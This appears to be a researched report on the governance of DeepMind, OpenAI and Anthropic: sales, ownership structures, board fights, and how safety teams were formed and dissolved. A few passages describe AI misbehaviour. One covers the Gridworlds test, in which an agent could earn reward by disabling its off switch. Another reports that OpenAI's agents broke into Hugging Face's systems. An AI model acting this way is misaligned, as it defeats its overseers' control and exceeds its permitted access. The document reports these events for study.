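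Legg met Hassabis at University College London, where both were doing neuroscience research. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and then a video game designer. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called him the most competitive person he had ever met, according to the blogger millicosm in *Book Review*. Hassabis planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, as he recalled in a June 2026 talk at Stanford Graduate School of Business. He took the dangers seriously, but hoped to avoid them by having a single careful project build AGI, with no race, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong essay on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims and cared more about who would control the technology. The three men started DeepMind in London in 2010.

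In 2010, few investors would back a company that planned to build AGI. Peter Thiel, a billionaire who funded Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, was a likely exception. Thiel, Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had started the Singularity Summit in 2006, a yearly conference on the promise and danger of superhuman AI. Hassabis and Legg spoke there in August 2010 and then attended a party at Thiel's house, where Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. Hassabis guessed that everyone else would be pitching, so he talked about chess, and Thiel invited him back to present the company. According to Salon, Thiel invested $1.85 million.

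Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested the following year. Yudkowsky's blog had persuaded him that AI could threaten human survival. Tallinn has said he invested in AI companies partly to be a voice for safety inside them, and in 2023 he said he thought the approach had failed. Elon Musk, who also took a stake, said he wanted to keep an eye on AI rather than make money. Small shareholders could do little more than watch. Musk tried and failed to arrange a rival offer to keep DeepMind away from Google, and the sale left him and Tallinn with cash instead of a stake.

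### The promises of 2014

By late 2013 DeepMind had a program that had learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, but it had no product and needed far more computing power than its investors would pay for. Google and Facebook both wanted to buy it. Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Google had won and had agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology. Suleyman had pressed hardest for the board. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. Hassabis later said that Google had also accepted a ban on military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's work.

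The founders had bargaining power that winter because they had a second bidder and could still refuse to sell, but they lost both advantages when the sale closed.

*The Economist*'s magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that Google and DeepMind had signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that would put any AGI DeepMind built under the control of the ethics board. This was a striking concession for a buyer on paper, but it would matter only once DeepMind had built AGI, and there was no agreed test for that. Google never published the contract or the names of the board's members. Because Google wholly owned DeepMind, it controlled both sides of the agreement. Unless the founders had rights of their own under the contract, nobody could have taken Google to court to enforce it.

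The board's only known meeting took place in 2015 at the headquarters of Musk's SpaceX. That December Musk and others launched OpenAI to compete with DeepMind. Musk, one of the overseers, was now a rival, which gave Google a respectable reason not to share its plans with outsiders again. OpenAI's launch also ended Hassabis's hope for a single project. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) bases its account of these years on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and on interviews with critics such as Suleyman, so it relies on Hassabis's memory of his own motives, though not exclusively.

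### The bid for independence

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a holding company, Alphabet, and turned some of its ventures into separate businesses. DeepMind's founders took this as an opportunity to begin negotiating for separate legal status. Parmy Olson, who revealed the talks in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021, reported that the founders had considered a structure used by nonprofit groups. They argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the AI they meant to build.

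In Britain, such a body is often a company limited by guarantee. It has members instead of shareholders, so nobody can gain control of it by buying shares. The members promise to pay a nominal sum if the company fails, and they normally take no profits. To turn DeepMind into one, Google would have had to give away a laboratory it had bought for hundreds of millions of dollars, and presumably keep funding it.

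Google had no need to agree. Under English law, a sole shareholder can dismiss a company's directors and rewrite its constitution by resolution. DeepMind also depended on Google for money. It lost £477 million in 2019, according to its accounts, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts that year. Nearly all of its revenue came from other Alphabet companies. Hassabis did look for money elsewhere. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) describes a hedge fund that he secretly built inside DeepMind to beat the investor Jim Simons. A very profitable fund might have changed the negotiation, but DeepMind remained dependent on Alphabet.

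The founders could have resigned, and many researchers might have followed. They would have left behind the code, patents and computers, and needed a new backer willing to lose several hundred million pounds a year. Google also had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, where several of the transformer's inventors had worked. A walkout would have hurt Google but not ended its AI research, so the threat was weak.

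The founders already had some idea of how this might end from DeepMind's medical work. In 2016 the company appointed a panel of outsiders to review its projects with British hospitals. The panel had a budget and could publish its criticisms, but it had no say over who owned DeepMind's hospital app. Suleyman promised that nobody would link patients' data to Google accounts or products. Two years later Google announced that it was taking over the team behind the app, and the panel closed.

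In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks on independence had ended and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. This board replaced the one promised in 2014, which was supposed to be independent of Google and would have had to restrain these executives.

### The merger with Google Brain

DeepMind still had one practical protection in its distance from Google's products, because it could build a chatbot without releasing it, as it did in 2022. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis first urged restraint, saying in Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* that he would "advocate not moving fast" or breaking things. *Book review* quotes him telling Mallaby a few months later, "This is wartime", and he said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

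In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of both. The merger made commercial sense because the two laboratories had been training competing models and splitting Google's chips. Hassabis brought in "strike teams", a method from the games industry that moves researchers onto shared code with a fixed goal. According to TBPN Digest, this helped Google's Gemini models overtake OpenAI's on benchmarks within two and a half years.

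Google needed Hassabis more that spring than at any time since the sale. In return, he got authority over a much larger group of researchers and responsibility for Google's main AI product. No report suggests that he used the moment to reopen the question of DeepMind's legal status. He may have stopped wanting a separate legal status. A separate laboratory would have had to bargain for chips just as the cost of staying at the frontier was rising sharply.

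### Safety research inside the company

Google's ownership explains only part of what happened, because people who worried about AGI were also a minority inside DeepMind. In *What just happened?*, a former member of its safety team writes that by 2018 Hassabis held almost all the executive power and Legg "seemed to be somewhat sidelined". Legg had recently founded two teams. One worked on the technical safety of AGI. The other, a secretive group that some staff called the "danger team", tried to build AGI.

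Both teams had trouble hiring because few of DeepMind's scientists took AGI seriously enough to join either. The safety team mostly took people without the usual machine-learning background, and the AGI team mostly got engineers. The AGI team trained agents to control virtual bodies in simulated worlds. It spent some time on a huge world called Gaia, where agents would hunt and eat each other. The team hoped intelligence would develop there roughly as it had in animals. The memoir's author does not think anything came of it.

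This is one person's recollection, and the author now thinks alignment researchers did a good deal of harm at all three leading companies. But the description of the two teams is specific and fits Legg's earlier writing. The people at DeepMind who were most afraid of AGI were largely the same people who were most eager to build it, because both attitudes start from the belief that AGI is possible soon.

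The safety team did publish useful work. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike, Legg and six colleagues, introduced eight small grid worlds that an agent moves around to earn reward. Each world also had a hidden score for whether the agent behaved as its designers wanted. In one, the agent could collect more reward by disabling its own off switch. The researchers trained two standard learning algorithms on the visible reward alone, and neither solved the set satisfactorily. The experiment is a toy, but it separated doing well on the stated objective from doing what people meant, and developers still confuse the two.

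Safety researchers gained influence when they worked on language models. Geoffrey Irving, who came from OpenAI, persuaded DeepMind to take these models seriously, which led to its own Gopher and Sparrow. Legg is now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist and leads an internal council on AGI safety, and the company has a Frontier Safety Framework. Google owns the company and can change both the council and the framework.

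### Weapons work and the change of leadership

The ban on military uses lasted longer than the ethics board. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon project, Google made its own public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that pledge in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon run Gemini on its classified systems for anything the law allows.

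Over 580 people at Google, some of them senior researchers at DeepMind, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's safety team, argued against the deal internally for months and resigned in June. A group of London staff began campaigning for a union, the first formal attempt at a frontier laboratory. They were trying to regain, through collective bargaining, some of the leverage that the founders had given up in 2014. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through a conciliation service.

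Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet on 5 August. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations without the title of chief executive and reports to Pichai, the head of Google (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan anonymously that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson replied that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Some staff were unhappy for other reasons, including late models and sixty-hour weeks, but nobody disputes that Kavukcuoglu now reports to Pichai.

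Hassabis may have wanted the change. He wrote to staff, in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he needed time to focus on the big picture. Semafor's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* suggests that his exit was gradual. One Google executive told Semafor that the new arrangement would help speed up AI.

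### Hassabis on slowing down

Hassabis has long said he would rather AI moved more slowly. In 2025 he told the *Guardian* that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the lab longer and done more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. At Davos in January 2026 he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). He said in the same session that a somewhat slower pace would be good for society but would require coordination.

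Hassabis made his fullest statement in July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that AGI was probably a few years away and that safety was a solvable problem "only if we give ourselves the time and space", which he said the field was not doing. He proposed an American standards body, funded mostly by industry and modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which the US securities industry regulates brokers under federal oversight.

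The body would first choose benchmarks and treat any model above a certain score as frontier-class. Developers would voluntarily hand over these models for up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

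*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on LessWrong, interprets that last provision as a way to keep options open, which seems right. Hassabis did not say what would trigger a slowdown, who would vote on it or how anyone would enforce it. The tests would also come just before release, after a developer has finished training a model and perhaps used it internally for months. A body with those powers could stop a dangerous product, but it would need further powers, such as access to training runs, to slow the research itself.

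In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his own proposal during a debate about an AI slowdown. Hassabis replied that the details needed work but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought getting companies and countries to agree could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties.

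Hassabis holds that everyone should be able to slow down together. He has not publicly offered to slow Google DeepMind on its own, and he stopped running it in August. In a message on the day of the handover, Pichai promised to "keep driving our momentum".

### Was the sale a mistake?

People who defend the sale can point to the research it funded. Google covered DeepMind's losses for years while the lab worked on problems with no obvious customer. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaFold predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins. DeepMind released those predictions for free, and the work won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Hassabis also ran all of Google's main AI research for three years, and governments listen to him partly because of that. In 2014, the realistic alternatives may have been selling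 to Facebook or staying small and independent and running out of money for chips.

Critics reply that by selling DeepMind, the founders gave up the independence that could have protected their purpose. After 2014, every safeguard needed Google's consent once it began to conflict with Google's interests, and each time Google refused. If DeepMind's leaders had influence, it should also show in Google's decisions, but it is hard to find a case since ChatGPT's release in which Google is known to have accepted a serious commercial loss because they thought a system too dangerous. Mallaby, who had spent many hours with Hassabis, told Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that regulation was urgent.

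The critics are right about control and the defenders about the science, but they disagree mainly about what an independent DeepMind would have done. Hassabis would have been in charge. He wanted caution but also badly wanted to win, and he was talking about wartime within months of ChatGPT's release. Legg's safety team would have been just as small. Independence would have let the founders refuse to work with the Pentagon and perhaps hold back a model, but they would still have had to find the money for the next one.

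## How did OpenAI change from a nonprofit into a commercial company?

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015, so nobody could buy it as Google had bought DeepMind. By 2017 they had decided that AGI would cost billions of dollars, far more than donors would give. By late 2025 OpenAI was a for-profit corporation in which investors and staff held about three-quarters of the shares, though the nonprofit still appointed the directors. OpenAI says each change since 2017 helped fund its mission, while its critics say each one weakened a protection the founders had promised.

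### The founding

Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he suggested that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology whenever the right use wasn't obvious. These messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn mostly from Musk's later lawsuit. They are better evidence of motive than a launch announcement because the founders were not writing for the public.

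Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever recalled his concern that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Still, Musk had doubts about the nonprofit form, and in November 2015 he told Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

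In its announcement on 11 December, reproduced in full in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), OpenAI said that a nonprofit could build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) has the same date but ends that sentence at "as possible", without "safely".

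The announcement also said that funders had committed $1 billion. Musk had pressed for that number because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, by its own figures, received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog was popular among rationalists, objected six days after the launch in a post titled *Should AI Be Open?* He worried about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He argued that if making such a system safe takes extra work, a careful developer will need longer than a careless one. Publishing everything gives the careless developer the same starting point, and a fast takeoff leaves no time to correct the result. Openness would therefore be a bad defence against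 an AI system that nobody can control, though a good one against a single company hoarding AI.

An acquaintance sent Musk the essay on 2 January 2016. Within the hour, Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science" so long as everyone benefited from the result. He added that sharing everything would help with recruitment for the time being, and Musk replied, "Yup."

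OpenAI's leaders had expected since its first month to give up openness, so its later need for money was not the only reason it did, contrary to what some critics claim. But the launch announcement contained no hint of this, and people who joined or donated because of the announcement had reason to feel misled.

### A safety-minded donor and a costly plan

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruist work on AI, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, which would be roughly a fifth of the total donations OpenAI reported. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Paul Christiano and her brother Dario, both OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy.

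Critics of the grant say it put the safety movement's money and reputation behind a laboratory that was trying to build AGI. Its defenders can point to the board seat. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined later that year. She was one of the directors who removed Altman in 2023, so the grant may have had more effect through the board than through the research it funded.

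Meanwhile, OpenAI was working on a system to play the video game Dota 2, and the system used far more computing power than expected. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, for up to $12 million plus running costs. He thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware", which is about what Anthropic now spends on computing in a quarter.

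OpenAI (2024) published the emails from that summer in a rebuttal to Musk's lawsuit. Brockman planned for OpenAI to stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company in 2018, and eventually turn into a government project. Musk agreed that a for-profit was the next step. By OpenAI's account, he then demanded a majority of the shares, full control and the job of chief executive, and in September he registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose. The others refused. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018, after telling them that OpenAI would fail unless it merged with his car company, Tesla.

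OpenAI chose these emails to support its side in a court case, so it may have left out material that would embarrass it. The emails do show that Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all thought in 2017 that the nonprofit form might no longer work, and that they were quarreling over who would control its replacement.

### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter setting out how it would pursue its mission. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said OpenAI's primary duty was to humanity. Unusually, it also said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

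No other frontier developer had made a similar promise, but the clause has gaps. OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, so its leaders would have to admit that a competitor was both ahead of them and trustworthy before the promise took effect. It doesn't apply if OpenAI is ahead, or if the leading rival seems reckless, which is when a race would be most dangerous.

The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence on safety. Clark (2018), then OpenAI's policy director, told a congressional committee that month that much of the lab's research was about "pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities".

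In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman cited the clause as one of the ways OpenAI's structure gave it good incentives. The principles he set out in April 2026, in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), have no equivalent clause. He instead expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Unlike the old clause, that could apply even when OpenAI is in the lead, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. The Charter is formally still in force, and OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the clause's condition.

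### How control worked after 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company inside the nonprofit, called OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company. Control worked like this:

1. The nonprofit's board chose its own members. It had no shareholders, so nobody outside could vote the directors out.
2. The nonprofit owned the general partner, the entity with legal authority to run OpenAI LP.
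3. Investors and staff became limited partners. They had a claim on profits but no vote on how the company was run, and they signed an agreement that put the mission ahead of their returns.
4. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could make up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that.
5. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

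OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that without a cap on profits, it might try to "capture value without bound" and release something catastrophically dangerous. Critics thought a hundredfold return was hardly a limit. The cap would indeed not affect a moderately successful company, but the founders expected AGI to be worth far more than any ordinary product, in which case most of the money would go to the nonprofit. According to press reports in 2023, OpenAI had agreed to weaken the cap by letting it rise 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years.

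Microsoft began investing four months later, and much of its investment was computing time. It received a share of future profits and a licence to OpenAI's technology, but no seat on the board. The licence excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it. Microsoft had no formal control, but OpenAI could not train or run its models without Microsoft's computers. Several senior staff, including the Amodeis, left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic.

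### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman. They were Sutskever, Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The other two members, Altman and Brockman, belonged to the management. The four announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They had told Microsoft only minutes earlier. Brockman resigned the same day.

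Nobody seriously disputed that the board was entitled to remove Sam Altman. The investors had signed agreements that gave them no say in the decision, and the votes of four of the six directors were enough.

But the directors had no way to make anyone stay. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and the computing power to continue their work. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the board's actions. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Over the weekend the directors appointed two interim chief executives in turn and approached Anthropic about a merger, which Anthropic declined.

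Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him.

OpenAI's defence rests on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in March 2024. It found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and the dispute had not been about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and Altman rejoined the board. Toner later gave details missing from the original announcement, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had more than once given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the independent directors a 52-page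 memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

The directors handled Altman's firing badly. They had no successor ready and refused to explain the decision to a frightened staff. Better preparation might have won over some employees, but the board would still have faced Microsoft's offer to hire them. The 2019 structure gave the board legal control of the company, but the company's value lay in researchers who could resign and computers that Microsoft owned.

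### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI next tried to remove the nonprofit's control. Investors were by then putting in billions on the condition that OpenAI change its structure. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, could halve its $40 billion commitment if that didn't happen by the end of 2025. Under the plan OpenAI announced in 2024, the company would become a public benefit corporation independent of the nonprofit, and its directors would have to weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would hold shares and run charitable programmes.

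A charity can't simply give away its assets, and state attorneys general enforce that rule. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, began a review in October 2024, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates, ran his own. A coalition of charities, labour groups and former employees petitioned them to block the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) said that it had complied with the law throughout and that many of the petitioners' arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

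The deal closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the new company, Microsoft holds about 27%, and other investors and staff hold the rest. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) points out that only one of the two largest holders, the Foundation, appoints the board.

| | 2019 structure | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit's board ran the company itself and chose its own members | The Foundation's board appoints the company's board |
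| Limit on investors' returns | A fixed multiple, up to 100 for the first investors | None |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | About 26% of the shares, plus rights to more |
| Weight of the mission | Above profit in every decision | The only consideration on safety and security; elsewhere, one of several |
| State oversight | General charity law | Regular meetings and advance notice of major changes |

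The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. While it holds them, it has the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and the company needs its written consent to change the mission, sell most of the business or give other shareholders a vote on directors. These terms appear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the deal closed. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, notes that the Foundation would keep this control even if it sold its entire 26% stake.

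The memorandum and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out much the same conditions. The most important concern a Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation rather than the company and can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but not sit on its board. Within a year, the Foundation also had to have a second director who was not on the company's board. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission, though the memorandum gives the state no explicit veto.

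The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presented these concessions as ensuring that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose. The attorneys general won substantial concessions, since the original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight altogether. But the Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the investors' caps. Suppose, hypothetically, that those caps had added up to $1 trillion and that OpenAI eventually paid out $10 trillion. The nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old terms. Its 26% stake would bring $2.6 trillion, plus whatever its rights to further shares were worth. The loss is largest if AGI makes OpenAI enormously valuable, which is the case the cap was designed for.

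OpenAI replies that the Foundation now has wealth it can use. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year, or about $1 for every $4,000 it held. That comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had held the new shares for only two months.

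The weakest point is the overlap between the two boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after the deal, found that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also served on the company's board. The exceptions were Kolter and Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and has warned for years that AI could escape human control, so he is hardly a token choice. Still, the other nine are expected to oversee themselves, with annual training on their separate duties. They could also vote to give up the Class N shares, since the memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board.

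Not For Private Gain, the coalition behind the petition, noticed a smaller gap in the Foundation's control. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but other shareholders can also remove them. If they removed a director for being too cautious, the Foundation could choose the replacement but might struggle to find anyone willing to be as cautious.

### The safety teams

OpenAI created several teams to work on the dangers of advanced AI and later closed them.

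**Superalignment** began in July 2023 under Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had moved from DeepMind. Its goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power "we've secured to date", a fixed amount that would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. But people familiar with the team told *Fortune* that it never received that amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

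Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company moved the remaining researchers into other groups and said this would integrate safety more closely with the rest of its research. It has never published how much computing power the team received.

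OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for AGI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. Brundage wanted to publish more freely and to be less biased than an employee could be. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree.

The **Mission Alignment** team lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. Its six or seven members explained OpenAI's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI called the team's closure a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". He did not complain publicly.

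*OpenAI Report Card* adds a fourth closed team, Preparedness, which assessed models for catastrophic risks. According to the report card, OpenAI dissolved the team just before its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The campaigners' summary dates all four closures after the restructuring, but OpenAI had closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness at least a year before it. Closing a team also doesn't prove that its work stopped. Leike's complaint is the strongest evidence of neglect, because he ran Superalignment, knew what it had asked for and gave up a senior post to make the complaint.

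Critics also emphasize a change in the mission statement on OpenAI's tax filings. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the filings year by year and finds that the one for 2024 dropped the word "safely", along with a phrase about not needing to make a financial return. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the removal of "safely" with the restructuring. The new statement, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, is nearly the same as the one in the 2018 Charter, which covers safety in a separate section. The change therefore seems less sinister than the closure of Superalignment, although it is odd for a company to remove that word from its mission while negotiating to become a for-profit.

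### The verdict and the delayed listing

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had taken his donations for a charity and turned it into a business for their own benefit. OpenAI answered that he had wanted a for-profit himself and was now trying to hold back a competitor. In May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion claim (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury did not decide whether the new structure serves the public, which remains a matter for the attorneys general.

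The case also made Altman's outside investments public. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, he holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. He, Brockman and D'Angelo all own part of the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. The campaigners call this self-dealing. The memorandum requires OpenAI to have conflict-of-interest policies but does not forbid such holdings.

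In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Altman began to talk about slowing down. He told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, and that it would be an ill-advised moment to do so "given everything happening with safety". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) also reports that the company had discussed pausing as its models reached new levels of capability, and that Altman hoped other developers and governments would act together. Altman defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure", saying the company had put up with it so that it could make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

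Safety may not be the only reason for the delay. Ma notes that in June, before the incident, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027. One of the main considerations then was the stock-market listing of SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then fallen sharply.

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the incident, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra a few days before the essay, and by November it had also released GPT-6.2 Astra. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that the company had also worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts.

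## Why was Anthropic founded, and who controls it?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they did not trust its leaders, so they had to show why anyone should trust Anthropic. They responded with an argument for building frontier AI carefully, and later with legal restraints on their own company. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public in the largest stock-market listing ever. Staff and investors now have far more money at stake if those restraints delay a product.

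### The split from OpenAI

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists seven founders: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dario Amodei had run research at OpenAI, and Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3. Kaplan and McCandlish had led the 2020 study that worked out scaling laws for language models. The group therefore had better grounds than almost anyone to expect models to keep improving as they grew larger.

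In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said the seven left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some said personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part.

These explanations are hard to separate, since anyone who distrusts his chief executive will probably also get on badly with him. People who leave to start a competitor also have a reason to describe the move as principled. But OpenAI's board accused Altman of a lack of candour three years later, which makes it less likely that the founders invented their distrust.

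### The founding argument

Anthropic's case for existing goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whether or not the people who fear it take part.
2. Much of the most useful safety research needs frontier models to work on, because some dangerous abilities and behaviours appear only in them.
3. A careful developer at the frontier can influence its rivals, and governments will listen to it.
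4. So people who worry about AI should build it at the frontier, and do so carefully.

Anthropic calls the influence it hopes to have on rivals a race to the top. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Dario Amodei made a version of the whole argument in a September 2026 essay, which NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes. He wrote that holding back would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, that building it too fast "is reckless", and that Anthropic had looked for a "middle way".

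The second premise was stronger in 2021 than it is now. Outsiders could not download GPT-3 then, so a researcher who wanted to examine a leading model's internals more or less had to work for the company that owned it. Outsiders can now download open-weight models, the best of which are some months behind the closed ones. But they still can't see how the closed developers train their models, or study the ones those developers keep private.

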